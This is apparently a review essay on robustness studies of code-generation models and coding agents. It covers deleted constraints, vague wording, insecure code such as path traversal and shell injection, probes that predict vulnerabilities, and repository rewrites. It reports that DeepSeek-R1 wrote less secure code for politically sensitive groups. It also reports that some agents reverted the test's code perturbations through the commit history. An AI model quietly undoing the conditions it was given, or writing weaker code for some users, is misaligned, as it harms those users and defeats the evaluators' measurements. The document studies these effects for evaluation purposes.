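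In the worked example, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest route is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the length of the longest single road, 4, and got 14. After Akli and colleagues deleted the line that limits each road's length to $10^9$, the model correctly searched for the longest route.

They suggest that the limit and a warning about overflow in the example had steered the model towards a memorised shortcut. They say the shortcut works when all the roads meet at one city. But even then the longest route runs along two roads, so the shortcut fails whenever there is more than one road. The deletion also removed nothing the program needed, because Python's integers don't overflow.

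Akli and colleagues examined all 54 LiveCodeBench tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 failed with the original prompt but solved after a constraint was deleted. They concluded that the constraint had led the model to misread the input format in 21 cases, choose a wrong algorithm in 19, and attempt a faulty optimisation in nine. Vaguer wording had similar effects. In a problem about exchanging currencies along a chain of countries, the original program worked backwards from the last country and returned 3 instead of 5. When "currency" was changed to "resource", the model wrote a correct program that worked forwards. The proposed explanation is that the financial wording had led the model to work backwards.

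These explanations may be right for some tasks, but the totals can be explained without them. Across the ten models, deletions fixed 294 failures on LiveCodeBench, while formatting noise, which removes no constraints, fixed 296. Many of the gains could come from giving the model slightly different text, which gives it another chance at a problem it can sometimes solve.

About as many tasks improved for several models as chance alone would produce, which weakens the strongest argument that the gains were not random. After deletions, 27 tasks improved for at least two models, compared with about 31 expected if each model's gains were spread at random over the 1,055 tasks. After vaguer wording, 69 did, compared with about 58 expected. Akli and colleagues call their study exploratory and say that establishing causes will take controlled experiments. Such experiments could compare deleting the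 suspected cue with deleting an irrelevant phrase of the same length.

There is some evidence that prompts can be too detailed. Zi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 92% on HumanEval with 200-word descriptions but 86% with the longest ones. On harder tasks in parallel programming, however, its score rose from 80% with 200 words to 97% with the longest descriptions. Those descriptions drew on the reference solutions and often spelled out the steps, so the gain isn't purely from clearer requirements. Even so, removing requirements to get better code would be a poor general strategy. Rewording a failed prompt while keeping its requirements also gives the model another chance, with less risk.

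### When the failing program is a fair reading

A program can do exactly what the altered text says and still fail the original tests, as the prism example illustrates. This objection applies to all these experiments.

Code that correctly follows some of the altered descriptions will fail the tests. One HumanEval task is to return the product of a number's odd digits, which Yang and colleagues shortened to "the product of the digits". For 3526, the correct answer in the tests is 3 × 5 = 15, but under the new description it is 3 × 5 × 2 × 6 = 180. They classify the variant as vague, but hardly anyone would read it as referring only to the odd digits.

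Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured failures on stated and omitted requirements separately. They removed requirements from 49 HumanEval problems and wrote, for each problem, one visible test of what remained in the description and up to three hidden tests of what they had removed. Each model saw the shortened description and the visible test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test in 94.3% of its runs, but on average 54.5% of its passing programs for a problem violated a removed requirement. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 92.7% and 63.5%.

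Whether a program met the hidden requirement depended mostly on whether the requirement matched what programmers do by default. When the task was to return a number's prime factors and the description didn't mention their order, every program returned them in ascending order, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first. When the task was to return the unique elements of a list, no program that passed the visible test sorted them. In another problem, the task was to swap the case of each letter, and the hidden requirement was to reverse the string if it contained no letters. All of Claude's programs missed this requirement, as nearly any programmer's would. For 45 of the 47 problems that Claude could be scored on, either all of its passing programs violated a hidden requirement or none did.

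A simple formula shows what the usual drop in pass@1 combines. Let $p$ be the pass rate with the original description. With the altered one, let $g$ be the share of programs that correctly implement some reasonable reading of the text, and let $h$ be the share of those whose reading matches the tests. If no other programs pass, the new score is $gh$, and the drop is

$$p - gh = (p-g) + g(1-h)$$

The term $p-g$ is a real loss of correctness, while $g(1-h)$ is the share of programs that fit the description but don't do what its author intended. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 give rough estimates of $g=0.943$ and $h=0.455$, so the score would be 43%. If $p$ were also 0.943, the score would drop by 51 points, and none of the drop would come from worse programming. Passing one visible test doesn't prove that a program is correct, so the true $g$ is probably somewhat lower.

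The objection doesn't apply to every failure. In one problem that Fang and colleagues altered, a program has to add cards to a stack and remove them. They deleted the guarantee that the stack would never be empty. The generated program then started with an empty stack and crashed, although the first line of the prompt still specified a stack of 100 cards. In another problem, they removed an example that turns `ABC` into `ABCBA`, and the program returned `ABCCBA`. The remaining text still required the shortest palindrome, so this output was also wrong.

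The deletions by Akli and colleagues probably cause both kinds of failure, and their scores don't separate them. A program that puts the number in the wrong place in `[1, 2, 3]` contradicts the example left in the prompt, so it is wrong by any reading. A tester can find such cases automatically by running every failing program on the remaining examples. Someone who doesn't know the original task should then judge whether each of the other failing programs is a reasonable answer to the altered prompt.

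Some unaltered benchmarks need the same check. *TestJack* (October 2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, classifies the prompts of 29 of the 113 tasks in one benchmark, DeepSWE, as underspecified. In one task, a flag could mean either that the view was at the end of a page or that it was both at the end and set to follow new text automatically. All 30 audited runs used the first meaning, while the reference solution used the second. The official tests accepted both because they covered only a case in which the two agree. A stricter test based on the reference solution would have failed all 30 programs for a choice that the prompt left open.

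A fair but unintended reading still gives the user the wrong software, so the full drop in score is a reasonable estimate of how much harm an incomplete description does, provided that the deletions resemble what people really leave out. The drop is a poor measure of a model's robustness, because even the best possible programmer would lose points. To compare models, a tester should score stated and deleted requirements separately, or give the same altered prompts to experienced programmers and measure how far each model falls short of them. If the model may ask clarifying questions, the tester can also count how often it asks about the missing requirement instead of guessing.

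## What small prompt changes do to the security of the code

Most prompts don't mention security. Someone who asks for a function that unpacks an archive rarely adds that the archive may come from an untrusted source, and ordinary tests don't cover that case. A program can therefore do everything the prompt asks, pass its tests and still be open to attack.

### Why security needs its own tests

This Python function unpacks an archive into a folder that the caller chooses:

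```python
def extract(tar_path, dest_path):
    with tarfile.open(tar_path) as tar:
        tar.extractall(dest_path)
```

The function works for any normal archive, but file names in an archive can contain `..`, which refers to the folder above. If the destination is `/srv/data` and the archive contains a file named `../../etc/passwd`, older versions of Python will try to write it to `/etc/passwd`, the list of users on many systems. A security test unpacks an archive like this and checks that nothing appears outside the destination. Python 3.14 blocks such names by default, so whether the function is vulnerable also depends on the Python version.

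Security researchers classify these faults with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue that gives each type of weakness a number. Writing outside the intended folder is called path traversal (CWE-22). Other entries cover forms of injection, in which a program inserts untrusted text into a database query or a shell command.

A function that does nothing can pass a security test, so researchers also report the share of programs that are both functional and secure. This share can't be calculated from separate scores. If 80 of 100 programs work and 50 have no weakness, anywhere from 30 to 50 could meet both conditions. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, however, most studies of methods for securing generated code have measured function and security separately, on different datasets.

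### Security with unchanged prompts

Recent models write working code much more often than secure code, at least on tasks designed to expose a weakness. Checkmarx's *The Weather Report* presents a 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models wrote working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% was secure. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws, initiated and funded the study, while an independent research organisation controlled its design and conclusions.

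The sources define the second range differently. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes it as the share of all answers that were both functional and secure. Checkmarx's page describes it as the share of functional code that was secure. In that case, the share of all answers that were both functional and secure would be somewhat lower, at roughly 20% to 34%.

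General advice to follow security best practice helped little, adding 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in existing repositories. When the models first had to write a threat model, which lists the likely attacks, 43% to 49% of answers were functional and secure. A security review afterwards raised this to 47% to 56%, but the two extra steps used four to five times as much computing as generating the code alone. In several cases, a model's plan included the right defence but its program did not.

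The repository tasks came from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests based on real open-source projects (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*). An agent using the older Claude 4 Sonnet solved 11.8% of them both correctly and securely. Among the agent's solutions that passed the functional tests, 79.3% were insecure.

For newer models, the main figures come from Veracode, which sells security tools. In October 2026, Veracode reported an average security pass rate of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest rate at 73%, up from a previous best of 68%. Veracode scans the code for weaknesses but doesn't test whether it works, so these rates don't show how often code is both secure and correct.

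Pass rates also differ widely between weaknesses, which the average doesn't show. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, lists Veracode's pass rates as 87.4% for cryptography, 83.7% for database injection, 18% for cross-site scripting (putting untrusted text into a web page) and 12.6% for log injection (putting it into a log file). Vonk points out that these four figures average 50.4%, not 62%.

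Veracode's spring test had 20 tasks for each weakness. If the October test used the same tasks, uneven task numbers can't explain the gap, and the breakdown must cover different models or results from the headline figure. Veracode also tested 18 models in October and only 11 in July, so the rise from 56% to 62% partly reflects a different set of models.

### One changed character

*Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, by Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy, tests whether small edits to a prompt affect the security of the generated code. The paper uses CWEval, a benchmark that pairs every task with a functional test and a security test. CWEval covers 31 types of weakness in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python.

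The table shows how three open models did with the original prompts. The first number in each cell is the percentage of programs that worked, and the second is the percentage that were functional and secure:

| Language | CodeLlama (70B) | DeepSeek-Coder (33B) | Qwen3-Coder (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 15.0 / 10.0 | 50.0 / 21.7 | 61.7 / 33.3 |
| C++ | 41.3 / 19.0 | 54.0 / 22.2 | 71.4 / 52.4 |
| Go | 40.4 / 14.0 | 36.8 / 15.8 | 63.2 / 38.6 |
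| JavaScript | 49.3 / 26.1 | 65.2 / 39.1 | 60.9 / 43.5 |
| Python | 76.0 / 40.0 | 82.7 / 38.7 | 88.0 / 56.0 |

The researchers then edited every token of every prompt in 18 ways. Six edits replaced one character with a random letter, six replaced three characters, and six replaced the whole token with one that the model represents similarly. Chance played little part because the models used greedy decoding. Across three runs of each original prompt, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases.

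One prompt asked for a Python function that unpacks an archive, returns True if it succeeds and "otherwise, if any error occurs" returns False. DeepSeek-Coder's code for the original prompt checked where each file would end up before unpacking. When an edit changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the new code checked that the archive and the destination existed but not where the files would go. Unpacking an archive that contained `../../etc/passwd` could then write a file outside the destination. The edit has nothing to do with archives or security, and the rule about True and False appears again later in the prompt.

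The original program isn't fully secure either. It accepts a file if the file's full path starts with the same characters as the destination. For the destination `/srv/data`, a file named `../data-old/x` ends up at `/srv/data-old/x`, which passes the check even though it is in a different folder. CWEval labels a program "secure" if it withstands the attacks in the test, so the program may still be vulnerable to other attacks of the same type.

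The prompt for a C++ task asked for the output of the `ls -l` command in "a user-provided directory path". An edit changed "path" to "LotY". Qwen3-Coder's program for the original prompt passed the directory name to `ls` as a separate argument, but its program for the edited prompt inserted the name into a shell command, so anyone who chose the name could run other commands. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the edit removed the clue that the name was untrusted. This seems doubtful, because "user-provided" remains in the edited sentence and appears again in the parameter's description.

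### How common the harmful edits are

These examples show that a harmful edit exists, but they don't show that a typical typo is dangerous. A 100-token prompt has 1,800 variants, and in their main comparison, Sternfeld and colleagues count a weakness as affected if at least ten of them change the result. If exactly ten do, a random edit of this kind has about a 1 in 180 chance of changing the result. That is a small risk for a single prompt, but a company whose developers send thousands of security-relevant prompts would run into it regularly.

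This count is similar to a worst-case score because it grows with the number of variants tried, so the researchers repeated it with thresholds of 1 and 50 edits. Python had the most affected weaknesses at a threshold of 1 and the fewest at 50, so many Python tasks have some harmful or helpful edits, but few have a lot of them. Fewer weaknesses reached 50 when the count included only edits that changed security without changing function.

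Sternfeld and colleagues conclude that the edits do more harm than good, but they calculate the harm only over tasks whose original program passed and the benefit only over tasks whose original program failed. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks start out functional and secure. If the edits break 8% of the results on those tasks and fix 2% of the results on the other 80, the loss and the gain are both 1.6 tasks. The overall rate of secure code stays the same, even though the rate of harm is four times the rate of benefit. Most of the baselines in the table are below 50%, so calculating the rates over different sets of tasks could explain at least part of the difference.

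Edits in the middle of the prompt did the most damage, on average. At most positions only a few of the 18 edits had any effect, so the exact characters mattered, but at some positions, often in the values of a worked example, nearly all of them had an effect. In one C task, changing the sample web addresses made Qwen3-Coder drop its check of each character in a subdomain. In a Python task, edits to "user ID" or to the sample ID made the model add a check that it had left out.

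In a second experiment at temperature 0.8, some edits also had significant effects, even after correcting for the large number of comparisons. Larger models weren't reliably more robust, since gpt-oss (120B) was more sensitive than Qwen2.5-Coder (3B), although in some languages the smaller model also had fewer secure results that an edit could make insecure. The researchers couldn't test the leading commercial models because the experiment needs many thousands of programs per model and access to the model's internal values.

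### Predicting a vulnerability before the code exists

Sternfeld and colleagues needed those internal values to test whether they could predict a vulnerability from the prompt. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They took the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written any code, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from it whether the program would be functional and secure.

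They measured the probes with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen secure case a higher score than a randomly chosen insecure one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.70 for each model, but it varied by type of weakness:

| Group | What the secure program needs | Examples | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input handling | An added check or conversion of untrusted input | Command injection (0.830), database injection (0.780) | 0.753 |
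| Secure defaults | One safer choice, such as a stronger algorithm | Predictable salt for a password (0.698), weak DSA cryptography (0.584) | 0.674 |

The researchers think the model must settle on a check early because it changes the structure of the whole function. A safer algorithm may differ by only one word, which the model chooses when it reaches that point. This explanation is plausible, and probing the hidden states during generation would test it. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.009, but the researchers assigned the weaknesses to groups by hand. If they did so after seeing the scores, the p-value is too low.

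An AUC of 0.753 is too low for a dependable warning system. If the scores of secure and insecure programs follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that catches 80% of the insecure programs would also flag about 45% of the secure ones. With an AUC of 0.674, it would flag about 58% of the secure ones.

Each probe also covers a single combination of model, language and weakness, and the researchers tested it on other variants from that same combination. It may therefore have learned which damaged words in a particular prompt lead to insecure code. The paper concludes that input-handling flaws "can be caught before generation", but catching them would require a probe that works on prompts with no variants in its training data.

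### Poorly written prompts

Random typos don't change what the user wants, but a poorly written request may leave out something that a secure program needs. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote 165 Python tasks at four levels of quality. Level 0 imitates an expert's precise request and level 3 a novice's, with missing details and contradictions. None of the prompts mentions security. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the programs. These are the percentages of working programs that had a weakness:

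| Type of weakness | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Control flow | 14.8% | 18.8% | 22.0% | 36.4% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection and similar faults | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Calculation | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |

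The researchers think that an unclear prompt leads a model to take the simplest approach, which is often insecure. For injection, the simplest approach is to join pieces of text, and a clear prompt doesn't discourage that. This would explain why the injection rate hardly changed.

Part of the rise comes more directly from the details that level 2 prompts leave out by definition, such as input validation and error handling. A program that doesn't handle bad input is more likely to have a weakness in handling exceptional conditions, so the expert's prompt in effect includes a security instruction. The result is useful to anyone who writes prompts, but it mostly shows the effect of removing requirements rather than of clumsy wording.

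Wang, Zhong and colleagues also reworded every prompt without changing its meaning or its level. The rate for each type of weakness then changed by at most 5.6 points, far less than the 36-point rise for access control between levels 0 and 3. This is consistent with the results for single characters, because flips in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

The evidence has some weak points. Language models judged the programs using expert checklists, and nobody tested the programs by attacking them, though a vote among three judge models showed the same trend. The paper also reports an agreement score of 0.89 between the people and the model that checked whether the prompts fitted their levels, but a note under the table labels this value a placeholder.

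Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested newer models on a related task, repairing vulnerabilities. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 to fix six serious flaws in real software, varying the style of the request and how accurate and complete its information was. Few patches closed every known line of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. This result combines all the scenarios, so it doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

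### Methods that are meant to make code secure

Several research groups have tried to make models write secure code by default. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these methods. SVEN adds learned values in front of the prompt to steer the model, SafeCoder trains the model further on security examples, and PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and revises the prompt until a scanner finds no more weaknesses.

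With the original prompts, the scanner CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs as secure, but 60% of them didn't work. For SVEN and SafeCoder, CodeQL's figures were 66.3% and 64.8%. Tessa and colleagues therefore combined two scanners, GPT-4o's judgement and unit tests that check both function and security. They then altered the comments and descriptions in the prompts, in some cases only in style and in others in ways that worked against security. The table shows the share of programs rated functional and secure, with the range over two kinds of change:

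| Method | Combined verdict, original | Combined verdict, changed | Unit tests alone, original | Unit tests alone, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 7.0% | 3.4–9.3% | 5.8% | 1.3–2.1% |
| SafeCoder | 10.2% | 4.3–9.4% | 3.0% | 1.3–2.8% |
| PromSec | 15.5% | 15.2–17.6% | 13.3% | 3.1–4.8% |

The paper bases its conclusions on the combined verdict, which supposedly requires a program to pass every check. If so, the combined result can't be higher than the result of the unit tests alone, yet it is higher in every row. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it almost exactly matches GPT-4o's verdict. The unit tests are the better guide. The new prompts hardly affected PromSec according to the combined verdict, but according to the unit tests, PromSec lost about two thirds or more of its successes.

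Very few of the programs were both functional and secure by either measure, even before the prompts changed. The underlying models, such as CodeGen, CodeLlama (7B) and GPT-3.5, are old and mostly small, and many of the failures come from their weak programming. The joint test doesn't include the same models without the security methods, so it can't show whether the methods helped.

### Words that have nothing to do with the task

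A prompt may describe who the code is for. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike tested whether such details affect DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied only the system prompt, a general instruction that comes before the user's request. The prompt described the model as a coding assistant, in some cases for a particular kind of organisation or place. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt.

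DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The company also reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which the Chinese government considers sensitive, led to significantly less secure code.

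The 27.2% rate needs some caution because it is the highest of 120 versions. Each version produced 250 programs, so if the true rate were 19%, the measured rates would typically vary by about 2.5 points by chance. The highest of the 120 would then be about 25% even if none of the added details had any effect, and 27.2% is only a little above that. A consistent effect across several related topics would be stronger evidence, but CrowdStrike gives the exact rate only for this combination. It also doesn't give the rate for an industrial control system in a place that isn't politically sensitive, which would separate the effect of Tibet from that of the setting.

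A language model scored the programs for security. On 85 of them that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. DeepSeek-R1 built one with a signup form and an administration page but no authentication, so anyone could open the administration page. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every website had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords with weak protection or none. Websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the program in its reasoning.

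CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow official political views may have linked these names with negative behaviour in general, but it didn't test this explanation. It advises testing a coding assistant in the setting where people will use it. That means including the organisation's real system prompt, since a benchmark run without it could miss an effect like this one.

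## Testing coding agents on altered issues and repositories

Unlike a model that answers in one pass, a coding agent works in a loop. It searches the repository, reads and edits files, runs commands, and uses the output to choose its next step. If it misreads an issue, a failing test may expose the mistake while the agent can still correct it. But the loop also creates more opportunities for error, because the agent can search for the wrong term, edit the wrong file or misinterpret a test result.

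The issue is only a small part of what the model reads. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using the scaffold Qwen Code averaged 258,700 tokens and 7.2 tool calls per solved task, or roughly 30,000 tokens per call to the model. An issue of 2,000 characters is about 500 tokens. The rest is the scaffold's instructions, file contents, command output and the record of earlier steps. A tester can therefore perturb the code around the issue as well as the issue itself.

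### Short requests in place of formal issues

People who file GitHub issues write for other developers and often include steps to reproduce a bug, but they usually write much less to a coding assistant. *Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, used patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite benchmark issues as these shorter requests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) separate the effects of wording and missing information. They point out that the earlier rewrites changed several properties of an issue at once, which makes it hard to tell which of the two lowered the scores.

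Kim and colleagues started with 718 opening requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions with coding agents. Of these, 88% described only the problem, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse. Among requests for a bug fix, 5% described what the program should do instead, compared with 74% of the benchmark issues.

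They then divided the issues of 381 benchmark tasks into the same kinds of information, rephrased them casually, and kept only what a typical user would include. One request was "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." The tests stayed the same. Seven models attempted each version three times with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model only a command line. All seven solved fewer tasks when given the short requests. The drop ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and averaged 6.4. It was 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for feature requests.

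For four of the models, Kim and colleagues removed the information step by step. The average changes, in percentage points, were:

| Step | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase, keeping all information | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| Remove extras (for bugs, also the environment and reproduction steps) | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 | Not applicable |
| Remove the motivation | Not applicable | −3.4 |

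For bug fixes, nearly all of the loss comes from missing information, mostly from a single item. Rephrasing had no statistically significant effects.

As with the shortened HumanEval descriptions, some of the failing patches may be reasonable solutions to what remains of the issue. Kim and colleagues merged SWE-Bench Pro's requirements into the issues before dividing them up, so removing the desired behaviour can remove what the hidden tests check. They also used only tasks that had every kind of information, so there was a lot to delete. The 6.4-point drop therefore overstates how much worse the agents programmed. Real users can also reply to the agent, which this test didn't allow.

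*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) found a much larger drop, from 43.8% to 23.7%, over 700 shortened versions of SWE-bench Verified issues. GPT-5 had removed up to three kinds of information from each issue. Error details, such as a crash message, had the strongest association with success, although the confidence intervals overlapped. Kim and colleagues never removed the description of the failure, which may explain part of the difference. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested only one model, Seed OSS 36B, and stopped it after 30 steps instead of 100, so it had less opportunity to find the missing details in the code.

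Short requests also changed the ranking of models. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. But their new scores are nearly tied, at 44.0% and 43.5%. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between the two models when a task counts as solved if at least two of three runs succeed. The shift in average scores is only 1.5 points, and these two models are one of 21 possible pairs.

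### Rewriting the code around the issue

Mahmud and colleagues left the issues alone and rewrote the repositories without changing what the code does. They wrote 14 transformations. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as renaming a local variable or swapping the two branches of an `if` statement. Others are deliberately odd, such as inserting dead code. Here is an invented function:

```python
def before(books, year):
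    found = []
    for book in books:
        if book.year < year:
            found.append(book)
    return found
```

Three of the transformations could turn it into this:

```python
def before(books, year):
    found = []
    label = "missing publisher"
    for book in books:
        if not not (year > book.year):
            found.append(book)
    return found
```

The comparison is now written the other way round, the double `not` has no effect, and the code never uses `label`. If the issue is about a missing publisher, the `label` line is a decoy, because a search for the phrase will find it even though it is unrelated to the bug.

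Mahmud and colleagues made each variant by combining three randomly chosen transformations. They applied these to the files that the developers' fix had changed and to some random others, so the agent would usually have to work in rewritten code. In a typical task, the transformations targeted about 7% of the lines. The researchers checked each transformation separately on three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and no test result changed. They didn't rerun the tests on every variant, so if a rare combination of transformations broke the code, the resulting failure would be counted against the agent.

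They used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved at least once. They ran Opus, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which made 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, editing and browsing, and can delegate parts of a task to subagents. Every task got the 20 original and 20 variant runs described earlier in each configuration for its benchmark.

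The average resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six the drop was statistically significant. The largest was 6.7 points. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Scaffold and benchmark | Resolve rate, original code | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 points |
| OpenCode, Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 points |
| mini-SWE-agent, Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 points |
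| OpenCode, Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 points |

These losses are small, given that no sensible programmer would write some of this code. However, the agents solved most of the original tasks, and the balance of losses and gains could be different on harder ones.

The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE-agent on Pro. About two thirds of it came from three of the 26 tasks, which lost 50, 35 and 35 points. The other 23 tasks lost about 2.4 points on average. Some tasks also improved a lot after the rewrite. For example, MiniMax with OpenCode's solve rate on one seaborn task rose by 55 points.

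### Do robustness rankings transfer?

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen was the most robust of the four models with mini-SWE-agent, losing 0.2 points, and the least robust with OpenCode, losing 5.5. Opus with mini-SWE-agent lost 1.8 points on Verified but 6.7 on Pro. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and codebase, so a model that withstands rewriting in one setting may not in another. They also conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust.

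Chance could explain a good part of this pattern. Suppose the variance between runs of the same task, $p(1-p)$, averages 0.08. With about 27 tasks and 20 runs under each condition, the standard error of one configuration's drop is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.08}{20\times 27}} = 0.017$$

or 1.7 points. If rewriting really cost every configuration 2.2 points, which is the overall average, 16 measured drops would typically range from about −1 to 5. The actual ones range from just below zero to 6.7. The same assumption gives a standard error of about 1.2 points for the gap between the scaffolds on one benchmark, and the measured gaps are 0.5 and 1.8.

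There is good evidence that rewriting does some harm, but weaker evidence about which agents it harms most. Results from one scaffold and one benchmark are not enough to justify choosing an agent for its robustness.

### How the rewrites misled agents

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 runs closely. They chose most of them for being unusual, so the cases illustrate what can happen but not how often it happens.

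In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, Opus searched for a keyword from the issue. The results included several of the unread decoy strings, which drew it away from the relevant code as intended. In a task from the testing tool pytest, Kimi misread a useful test failure. The code under test included a log message that a transformation had split into two joined strings. Kimi blamed the split string for the failure, rather than its own edit, and submitted a wrong patch.

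Other agents removed the perturbation. Working on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax looked through the commit history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and reverted it. Agents often restored the original code when variants contained many decoys, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. A run with restored code is a poor test of an agent's ability to work with the rewritten version. On the same project, Opus instead simplified some of the odd conditions as part of its patch. This may improve the code, but each extra edit could also introduce a bug.

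### Extra cost as a warning sign

An agent may still solve a task after a rewrite, but at a higher cost. Mahmud and colleagues therefore compared the costs of successful runs only. On SWE-bench Verified, the cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent. Short requests had a similar effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where six of the seven models became more expensive, by an average of 6.2%.

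Cost can thus reveal a difficulty that the resolve rate misses, but some of the increase comes simply from reading more text. Most of the transformations make files longer, and input tokens per step rose in 13 of the 16 configurations. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9% on Verified. A useful control would instead lengthen the files by the same amount with plain comments. If the cost rose just as much, the agent wouldn't be having particular trouble with the rewritten logic.

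Opus with mini-SWE-agent took fewer steps on the rewritten code in all 28 Verified tasks, about 20% fewer on average, but wrote more than twice as many tokens per step. On Pro, the number of steps barely changed. This pattern looks suspicious because random rewrites would be unlikely to affect every task in the same direction on only one benchmark. A difference in how the two sets of runs were set up seems at least as likely to explain it as the rewrites themselves.

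The form of code may also affect how many tokens agents use. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 465 sets of changes written by agents. When the maintainability score was one point higher, other agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens to review and fix the code, after adjusting for the size of the change, the programming language and the repository. Complicated methods and conditions predicted higher token use for fixing the code, but duplicated code didn't. This is a correlation, so something else about the cleaner changes may have reduced token use.

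### Unfamiliar names

Mahmud and colleagues renamed only local variables. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed a project's own functions, classes and files. For example, `QuerySet`, a central class in the web framework Django, could become `LedgerSuite`. Software between the agent and the repository showed the agent the new names and translated its commands back to the original ones. The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered definitions within files and rewrote the code near each bug.

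Together, these changes lowered pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points for four models, including GPT-5.1. Of the four kinds of change, renaming caused the largest drop. The agents also took more actions, and over 80% of the extra ones were for exploring the repository.

Some of this drop could be because the new names are worse. "Ledger" is a misleading word for a database query and would slow down a human programmer too. But there are signs that the models relied on memory. Given only part of the issue and no code, they recalled specific details for more than 65% of the tasks, and parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%. On issues that were newer than the models, the same changes raised the cost but barely changed pass@1. If the new names were the main obstacle, scores should have fallen there too. Part of the drop on SWE-bench Verified is therefore probably due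 to contamination, which wouldn't affect an agent working on a company's private code.

### Starting from someone else's unfinished work

Agents often take over code that another agent or a person has worked on. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this earlier work looks finished but isn't. They had three models attempt tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, and Terminal-Bench, where the agent operates a whole machine from the command line. They kept 198 attempts, on 111 tasks, that the first agent had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests.

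A second agent then started from the state the first had left behind. It received the original request and no notice that an earlier attempt had failed. The request, tests, scaffold and budget were the same as for a clean start. These are the success rates:

| Agent | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 14.3% |
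| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 38.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 71.4% | 36.5% |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 42.9% | 20.6% |
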